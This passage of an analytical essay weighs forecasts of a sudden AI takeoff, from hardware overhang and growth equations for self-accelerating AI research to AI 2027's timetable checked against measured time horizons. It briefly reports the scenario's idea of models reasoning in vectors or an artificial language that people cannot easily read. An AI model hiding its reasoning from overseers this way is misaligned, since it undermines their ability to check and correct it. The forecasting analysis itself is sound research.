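| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 3.9 |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 6.6 |

Greenblatt rounds the first two to between 30 and 300 times. The estimates are rough, partly because progress can look faster between two points in one training run than between two separate, well-tuned runs. They also depend on developers having to wait for more compute, which may not be necessary for a method discovered late.

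### Hardware already built

If researchers discover an efficient method after companies have built enormous data centres, those companies could immediately give it far more compute than it needs. People often call this possibility a hardware overhang. Suppose Byrnes is right that 2 × 10^22 operations can train a human-level system. GPT-4's training used a thousand times as many in 2022. A company could then supply the extra compute in the first two rows of the table with 2022-era hardware, and the two-to-four-year wait would shrink to the length of a training run. The amount in the third row would be harder to supply.

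The findings about the Transformer strengthen the argument in one respect. The Transformer's advantage grew slowly because budgets grew slowly, but a similar method invented now would show its full advantage at large scale as soon as someone ran it on a large cluster. The findings also make a breakthrough on very little hardware less plausible, because a method whose benefits depend on scale may look unremarkable on a few GPUs. Epoch AI notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most also work best at scale, even though DeepSeek was short of high-end chips.

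Scott Alexander draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the existing hardware in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that a company could quickly give a new method enough compute to train brain-sized models. But he expects companies to keep scaling language models until that stops working, and only then to try other proposals. On this view, the hardware prevents a long delay before the new method takes over, and progress continues from about where language models left off, at about the same rate, without a jump.

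Who is right depends on how good the new method is when someone first runs it with a lot of compute. Greenblatt expects weak versions first. Developers could combine these with language models or with imitation of human text and sell the results, so the new method would contribute to the existing trend before surpassing it. Byrnes answers that imitation would hinder a brain-like system, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of repeating it. He compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies a very different forecast, in which language models first automate a large share of human work and the new method then overtakes the best humans over a year or two, using a vast amount of compute.

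Suppose the full method is about 1,000 times as efficient as present ones, and the gain comes from ten improvements that each double efficiency. If the field finds one every four months, the gain takes more than three years, and other groups have time to notice and copy the early improvements. If nothing works until all ten are in place, the gain arrives at once. The history of the Transformer suggests something in between. The Transformer was by far the largest single advance in the table, but researchers had been using attention, its central component, in translation networks since 2014.

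Competition makes a long secret lead less likely, though it doesn't guarantee that partial versions of a method will be useful. Companies are also less likely to overlook a method that does well in small tests than one that does well only in expensive ones. The argument about unused hardware is a good reason to think that an effective method could spread quickly once someone has it, but it doesn't show that the first working version would already be effective.

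### Forecasting a discovery

When nobody knows the method, forecasters can't name the training step that would produce the ability, so the SOURCE test can't require it. They can still say how likely a discovery is, how large it would have to be and what people should see first. Requiring more would be unfair, since nobody in 2010 could have described the Transformer.

Alexander suggests estimating the chance of discovery with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something grows with the time that has already passed. If the last comparable advance was T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years, 36% within five and 74% within 25. These estimates are broadly compatible with Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years, though they give more weight to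 an early discovery.

The result depends on which advance one starts from. Alexander's list also includes the reasoning models of 2024, and starting from those, the chance of another comparable advance reaches 25% in eight months. It takes over five years to reach 25% if one starts from deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The rule also doesn't predict what the discovery would do. An advance as important as the Transformer might make AI much cheaper without making the sudden arrival of superintelligence any more likely.

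Forecasting a sudden jump requires multiplying several probabilities. Suppose there is a 36% chance of a major new method within five years, a 10% chance that such a method would lead to superintelligence, and a 30% chance that, if it did, it would do so within a year of its first impressive results. The combined probability is about 1%. Raising the last two figures to 30% and 70% gives nearly 8%. These inputs are invented, but writing them down shows where people disagree. Byrnes and Alexander could both accept the first figure and still differ enormously on the chance that superintelligence would follow within a year.

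Byrnes does better than most forecasters on RESOURCES and MEASURE because he gives the compute, the person-years and the period over which the jump would happen. FIT is harder to apply because the method has no record of its own, but his estimate can be compared with past changes of method, and it is higher than all of them.

EXPOSURE is the weakest point, since Byrnes expects almost no warning. On his account, a brain-like method would look irrelevant today whether superintelligence were two years away or decades away. A language model that founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help would still refute his claim about the limits of language models. A brain-like system that was already commercially useful, but that hundreds of person-years of further work had failed to make superhuman, would refute his claim about the short gap. For evidence in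 his favor, supporters could look for small systems that learn language or new games from very little data, and check whether their lead over language models widens as compute increases.

People on both sides of this debate can misuse the idea of an unknown method. One error is to assume that the method has whatever properties a forecast requires, such as being efficient enough for a small team to use, strong enough to overtake every rival, and useless until just before it produces superhuman AI. No test of an existing system can challenge these assumptions. Each property may be possible, but each needs its own evidence, and the human brain is much better evidence for the first than for the last.

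Sceptics make the opposite error when they treat today's method as the last one. Someone who argues that language models can't reach general intelligence has not shown that general intelligence is far away. The basic design of language models has already changed once in the past decade, and developers have since added large-scale RL. A forecast that extends current trends should allow for another change, even if its author can't say what it will be.

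Byrnes acknowledges that the forecast has no SOURCE, and it does better on RESOURCES than most. It fails on DEPENDENCE because the speed it predicts comes almost entirely from assuming that very little work separates the first impressive version from a superintelligent one. The Sable story fails on SOURCE if read as a forecast, because it assumes the steep gain from parallel scaling that a forecaster would have to explain.

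## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

A sudden jump might happen without a new learning algorithm if AI systems took over the ordinary research that improves present methods, and each better model did that research faster than the last. If progress keeps accelerating this way without any growth in hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. This is the modern form of Good's argument. Economists have turned it into equations whose quantities researchers can try to measure, which nobody managed to do for Bostrom's relation between effort and recalcitrance.

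*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### The growth equation

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a model can do with a fixed amount of compute. E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ describes the gain from more researchers working at once. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the staff only doubles the pace, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The software's growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is A^(−β) E^λ, so when β is above zero, the same staff achieve a smaller percentage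 gain each year as the software improves.

While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of k^λ A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a constant rate when r equals 1, and slows when r is below 1.

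The ratio r can also be estimated from history. If the growth rate A^(−β) E^λ stayed constant while humans did the research, extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so software must have grown r times as fast as effort. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which divides the time the next doubling takes by the same factor. The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for the current pace of software progress.

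| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | half a day | 9.7 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. With an r of 1.2, which is enough for an explosion in the economists' sense, they still take more than two years from today's pace. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, but a forecast of months needs a good deal more than that.

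### Why the equation reaches infinity

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. At r = 1.2 in the table, A becomes infinite after 35 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, and their own figures show how close that point is to their forecast. They use average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, from which they calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Extending the same calculation gives:

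| Pace relative to the start | Time since full automation | Next doubling | Total gain in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | – |
| 10 | 17.1 months | 14 days | 370-fold |
| 100 | 18.8 months | 33 hours | 130,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 19.0 months | 3.3 hours | 49 million-fold |

A tenfold pace, at which a year of progress would take about five weeks, is at least arguable. Less than two months later, software in the equation gains about six times as much as the 22,000-fold improvement estimated for 2012 to 2023. In the last row, software doubles in about three hours, though a frontier training run can take three months.

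In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the infinity to the assumption that every improvement feeds back immediately. In reality each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Under Bostrom's relation, the equation dA/dt = A² made intelligence infinite at t = 1 when A started at 1. If the improvement instead arrives once per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite at every step. Ord proves that A can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

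He thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could shorten the loop that far. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI systems shortened the generation time from human to machine timescales, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off as the software approached some limit. If so, the growth equation could describe the first of these periods well but not the other two.

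*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that any fixed delay in the loop prevents A from becoming infinite, though growth can still be fast. In the paper's delayed model, with Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings achieved so far would eventually double about every six months.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r is above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast software efficiency doubled in several areas with how fast research effort grew, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,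 compares these with other published estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Area | Study | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

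Ho and Whitfill's third area has an interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. The studies also share some authors, with Eth and Davidson among Chan's co-authors, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups.

A more serious weakness of the historical data, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that compute grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce. Some gains, like the Transformer's, depend on that compute, so crediting them entirely to researchers makes r too high for a period when hardware stops growing. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better harnesses, which have brought large gains since 2024, and this omission makes r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who published papers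 in an area, which could err in either direction.

The average λ of 1.40 also looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Growing compute may explain this too. The value of λ matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, and r gives only their ratio. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months.

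The discussion so far concerns diminishing returns, the best-studied of the four quantified obstacles in this section. More historical data of the same kind will not settle how strong diminishing returns are, because the amount of compute kept changing too. A company could learn more by giving research teams of different sizes the same hardware and comparing how much each improves training efficiency.

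### Cheaper researchers and better ones

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research output AI systems get from a unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. In his model, an explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

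Efficiency gains alone let AI systems finish their own tasks faster and faster, but the systems then have to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows. The slower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each.

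For efficiency, he pools four estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Together they imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the natural logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work a longer horizon would automate. In his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

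The estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work may be too high. At that rate, three doublings would leave only 7% of the work, yet METR's tasks are much shorter than many research projects. If research contains more long tasks than METR's collection does, each doubling would automate less of it. The bottom of Tadepalli's range is 30% per doubling.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them.

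| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a simplified model. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Researchers could narrow that range by measuring each month how much inference compute the best models need to reach a fixed score.

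The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It always keeps some tasks for humans. It also treats an AI with much better research judgement than any human as only a more efficient one, which may make an explosion look harder.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues started from present-day productivity and asked whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems could not yet do this, though newer ones were probably getting close. Cunningham and Whitfill introduced the paper in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026).

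Faster progress alone doesn't show that a company has passed the threshold. *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in Hyperdimensional, cites METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and the objection that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster. To test for a self-sustaining loop, researchers would have to estimate how much of the gain would remain if the spending stopped growing.

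Even then, an acceleration is hard to recognise early. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10% and Chan and colleagues' average values are right, an observer who knew the earlier rate exactly would need to see roughly 29 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5%. By then software would be about 16 times as efficient and progress nearly three times as fast. Real observers know much less, since companies keep most improvements secret.

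The futurist Ramez Naam is far more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his threshold is equivalent to r = 1, this implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below every interval in the table of estimates. Noisy data alone cannot explain a disagreement this large.

Much of it could come from the step E = kA. If doubling A multiplies the useful research workforce by 2^m instead of 2, the condition for acceleration becomes m × r > 1. With r at 1.39, m has to exceed 0.72. A loop as weak as Naam's would need an m of about 0.07 to 0.14, so doubling the quality of the software would add only 5 to 10% to useful research labour. That seems very low if the extra labour goes into work that many agents can share, such as testing thousands of small changes, but it is more plausible if progress depends on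 a few hard ideas. Chan and colleagues themselves call a linear relation "potentially questionable" for gains in capability, so neither side can simply assume a value for m.

### Compute for experiments

Most proposed improvements to AI training don't work, and researchers find out which ones do by training models. Automated researchers would therefore compete for hardware for their experiments as well as hardware to run on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily additional research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Their estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily, depending on how they model the experiments.

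The answer varies so much because it depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier model. Suppose a company's hardware can run 100 experiments a month, each 1% the size of a frontier training run, and better algorithms then double training efficiency. If a useful experiment has a fixed size, such as training a small model to a certain loss, the company can now run 200 a month. But the better algorithms also double the effective compute of the frontier run. If experiments must stay at 1% of that, they double in size too, and the company can still run only 100 a month, even with a million more researchers.

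Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. The outcome therefore depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. The history of the Transformer suggests that small tests can badly underestimate a good idea. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that thorough tuning made scaling laws reliable even in very small networks. Automated researchers might be especially good at such tuning, although it also uses compute.

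Companies could publish useful evidence on this without revealing their methods, by reporting how often changes that helped at a thousandth of the compute used for a frontier model still helped in the final training run, and by how much.

### Data

Text from the internet is also running short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that its supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, and human experts may struggle to write useful examples for a model better than they are. RL with checkable answers avoids both problems because models learn from their own attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that an AI can write many mathematics problems and keep only those with verified answers.

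AI research is fairly well suited to learning by trial and error, because an agent can change a training procedure, run it and see whether the loss falls. In biology, feedback may come from slow and expensive laboratory work. An AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software while its knowledge of other fields lagged behind.

Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not let present methods excel where there is no clean way to grade the output. An explosion could therefore raise A hugely without producing superintelligence. Whether it produces superintelligence depends on how well gains from RL carry over to work without a checkable answer.

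### Tasks that still need people

Even when humans do only a small share of the tasks in AI research, their work can limit total output. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research that a partly automated organisation could do with unlimited compute for its AI systems. The limit is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the humans could do alone, where α is the automated share of tasks and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, every task is indispensable. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

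| Share of tasks automated | Limit when σ = 0 | Limit when σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The limit is far higher at 99% than at 90%, especially if researchers can work around the tasks that AI does badly. Davidson, Houlden and two other economists reached a compatible result in a 2026 model of software and hardware research, in which fast enough automation could bring explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But the right-hand column uses a value of σ from a model of the wider economy, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

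Naam offers some evidence that automation is further behind than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the first seven months of 2026. If the horizon for real research tasks is not growing, Tadepalli's returns to capability are far too high, because he assumes that it grows as fast as the horizon METR measures. But the data may understate progress if staff gave the models harder work as they improved. Repeating a fixed set of real research tasks with each new model would show whether the horizon is growing.

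### How long a training run takes

In Chan and colleagues' example, software doubles every two weeks by the time progress is ten times faster. A frontier model that takes three months to train would then be six or seven doublings out of date when it was finished, so companies would have to change how they train models.

After a 370-fold gain in software efficiency, a company could train a model as good as its old one in about six hours instead of 90 days. A longer run would produce a better model, and a full 90-day run would produce a much better one. The company would have to choose between finishing sooner and improving the model more.

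Companies could also keep improving one model through short RL runs and new harnesses. Ord doubts that these short loops could run for long by themselves, since an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness would soon exhaust what the unchanged model can do. To test this, a developer could freeze a pretrained model, let AI systems improve everything around it for a year, and record whether the monthly gains shrink. Ord also suggests that companies report their generation times for pretraining and RL. If pretraining rounds stayed at three months while other rounds shrank to days, forecasters would know to look for the limit in pretraining.

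### Counting copies as researchers

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff start with the size of the automated workforce. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a leading company would go from a few hundred researchers and engineers to more than 100,000 times as many. Chan and colleagues explain how to reach such numbers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per attempt gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million.

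This calculation estimates how much text the models could write. Converting that into a number of top researchers requires assuming that each copy works at expert level and costs no more to run than current models. Chan and colleagues state this assumption, but many people who repeat such numbers leave it out.

Even expert copies would contribute less than their number suggests. They have the same weights, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Extra attempts help only with problems the model can already solve occasionally, and someone has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a proof but hard for a research strategy. And if 20 million copies shared a million GPUs for experiments, there would be one GPU for every 20 copies.

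Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. He finds that using many agents helps a lot with speed, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and loss. The data are sparse, and today's agents may be poor at dividing up work, but these findings are still a reason to measure how much another thousand copies would help before assuming that they would.

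Aschenbrenner expected the 100,000-fold workforce to speed up progress in algorithms only about tenfold, from half an order of magnitude a year to five orders of magnitude. That corresponds to a λ of 0.2. With the λ of 1.40 from the historical averages, the same workforce would speed up progress ten million times. That figure is not credible, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. A forecaster who counts copies therefore has to choose how much to discount the extra labour, and the predicted speed-up depends almost entirely on that choice.

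### Treating every bottleneck as a wall

An input that AI systems can't multiply, such as experiment compute or human judgement, may prevent progress from accelerating, or it may only limit how far the acceleration goes. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake when they infer from such a bottleneck that progress won't accelerate. If humans have to do 10% of the tasks and nothing can replace them, the limit in Tadepalli's formula is still ten times the research they could do alone. A minimum generation time in Ord's model still allows steady growth at machine speed.

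Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They are probably right, and the growth equation already includes this effect whenever β is above zero. Like Thorstad's examples, the effect makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

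Even an r below 1 allows a burst of rapid progress. If r is 0.8, β is 1, and full automation immediately provides ten times as much useful research effort as the human staff did, progress becomes 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, but software still improves a thousandfold in 14 months, instead of the 7.6 years in the first table. The pace returns to its old level only after thirteen doublings. The difference might not matter to people living through such a burst, but it would not count as a software intelligence explosion because it doesn't sustain itself.

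The tenfold increase in that example is assumed, and a shortage of compute for experiments could cancel it on the first day. A sceptic who cites that shortage should also say how much research a fixed cluster can support and how that amount changes as algorithms improve.

The growth models do well on EXPOSURE because they turn the dispute into quantities that AI companies could measure, including r at fixed compute, the rate of efficiency progress and the generation time. They fall short on DEPENDENCE as forecasts of an explosion. Estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, and the predicted acceleration may not happen if useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do.

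## AI 2027 compared with measured progress

Equations for self-accelerating research do not give dates. The best-known attempt to supply them is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. They made their predictions concrete so that people could later judge who had been right, and more than a year and a half of their timetable has now passed.

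### The timetable

AI 2027 measures the effect of AI on research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to compute growth, so a multiplier of 2 makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

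| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents are impressive but unreliable | – |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds data centres for training runs of 10^28 operations | – |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with OpenBrain's own research | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | A version of Agent-1 at a tenth of the price unsettles the market for junior programmers | 2 by the end of the year |
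| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | AI systems do most of the research | 10 |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | – |

The tenfold figure comes from a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the earlier figures come from AI 2027. AI 2027 forecasts that very high multipliers won't last. In one example, a multiplier of 100 halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every 3.65 days, but the cost halves only five to ten times before research reaches its limits. The forecast therefore avoids the infinite growth that the simplest research equation produces.

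Some of the early entries have held up. In the scenario's early 2026, Agent-1 solves well-specified programming problems extremely quickly but can't beat video games it hasn't played before. Real frontier models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, although GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% by September. Other entries are hard to check. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, but OpenAI doesn't publish the compute behind its models.

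The AI 2027 team estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, and progress in 2026 at 70 to 90%. At those rates, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive between August 2027 and January 2028. This simple extension probably understates the delay, because in the scenario each advance speeds up the next, so slow early advances should also slow later ones.

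### How the models are supposed to improve

The story of Sable assumes that more processors would make the AI suddenly more capable. *AI 2027* describes training in much more detail. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on large amounts of synthetic data and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. It also runs RL almost continuously on games, programming and research problems, and updates the weights every day with data the previous day's version produced. Most of this extends what companies already do with synthetic text and automatic graders.

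Agent-3 needs two further advances. One is reasoning in vectors instead of words, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". A model that writes out its thoughts passes on only one token at each step, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16.6 bits (log2 of 100,000). The vectors that pass between a network's layers contain thousands of numbers, so feeding one back into the network could carry more than 1,000 times as much information.

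Researchers at Meta tried neuralese in 2024, but AI 2027 reports no known use of it in a leading company's frontier model, and suggests this is because it makes training less efficient. In ordinary pretraining, the network can predict every token of a known sentence in parallel, because the text already supplies the input for each position. With neuralese, each position needs a vector that the network has yet to compute, so the network has to process the tokens one at a time. AI 2027 guesses that the benefits will outweigh this loss of efficiency by April 2027, as techniques improve and post-training becomes a larger share of training.

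The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. A developer first uses far more computation than usual on each problem, for instance by letting a model think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. The developer then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo learned in roughly this way, by searching through possible moves and then training the network on the results.

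The method works only if there is a way to tell which answer is better. In AI 2027, models are good enough by March 2027 at judging "more subjective things", such as the quality of finished work, and OpenBrain later trains research judgement the same way. Much of the later acceleration depends on this assumption, and nobody has yet shown how far RL carries over to work without a reliable grader.

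AI 2027 allows for substitutes. If neuralese doesn't arrive, models might learn to think in an artificial language that people can't easily read, and the story would go on much as before. One wrong detail therefore wouldn't be enough to refute the forecast, and the absence of neuralese in April 2027 would be weak evidence about whether the forecast of speed was right.

### Fitted trends and informed guesses

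AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on extending straight lines through past data on compute, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027, it raises these trends to allow for AI systems speeding up research, and it describes the results as much less predictable.

The multiplier of 4 is an example of how much the forecast relied on judgement. AI 2027 has OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, and equates them to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. It expects this workforce to make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because of other bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming. This is much more cautious than counting every copy as another researcher. But nobody has observed such a workforce, so the number could not have come from historical data. On the Lawfare podcast, Lifland introduced the effect of a superhuman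 programmer on research with the words "what we hypothesize".

About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also informed the scenario. These can expose inconsistencies between its steps, but they don't measure how fast AI improves.

### How the shape of a curve sets the date

AI 2027 relies heavily on METR's time horizon to date the arrival of the superhuman programmer. It noted that the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. It said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI systems could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

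The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the curve behind this forecast in 2025. A simple calculation reproduces the difficulty. If the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, it has to double 13 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table shows when it would get there under four assumptions about how long the doublings take.

| First doubling | Change with each later doubling | Date of a one-year horizon |
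|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | October 2032 |
| 4 months | None | July 2029 |
| 4 months | 10% shorter | September 2027 |
| 4 months | 15% shorter | February 2027 |

The forecast gives a date in 2027 only if it assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last. Early data can hardly test that assumption. The first three doublings take 12 months if each takes four months, and 10.8 months if each after the first takes 10% less time than the one before. That five-week difference is hard to detect when the estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two or more.

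With a curve of this kind, a forecaster could also be badly wrong about present ability and get almost the same date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028. If the starting horizon had been 16 times shorter, the steady four-month trend would reach a working year 16 months later, but the accelerating curve would reach it only three and a half months later.

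Progress could still accelerate. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning something new. If long tasks mostly reuse the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes, later doublings could be easier. This makes a steepening curve plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the curve would steepen, which the forecast date depends on.

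A July 2025 update to AI 2027 moved its median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later, though it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. A correction in December 2025 replaced the curve in the scenario's graph of time horizons, which had been generated incorrectly, with a trajectory that the forecast's model had actually produced.

### The horizon trend in 2026

Measured horizons have grown quickly since then. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists horizons at a 50% success rate of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between the first two models and about every three and a half months between the last two. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's updated tasks, puts the current growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before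 2024.

This acceleration is not necessarily the kind that produces a date in 2027. Epoch AI found that two straight lines fitted the horizon, among other measures, better than a curve that keeps steepening, so the horizon's growth rate may have risen only once, when reasoning models arrived. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer increase RL compute so fast.

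The scenario requires much faster progress than the present rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the subject, found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still held for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon was about two and a half hours. Reaching a working year from there would take nearly ten doublings. At three and a half months each, they would take until around the end of 2028. To reach a working year by March 2027, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks from February 2026.

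Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but METR's tasks are too short to give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and the forecast depends on the part of the curve just beyond that. METR's original paper also found much lower performance on messier, less structured tasks, so a measured horizon of one year on tidy programming problems would not show that a model could do a year of a researcher's work. AI 2027 itself describes the horizon a superhuman programmer would need as very uncertain.

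### The likeliest year and the middle estimate

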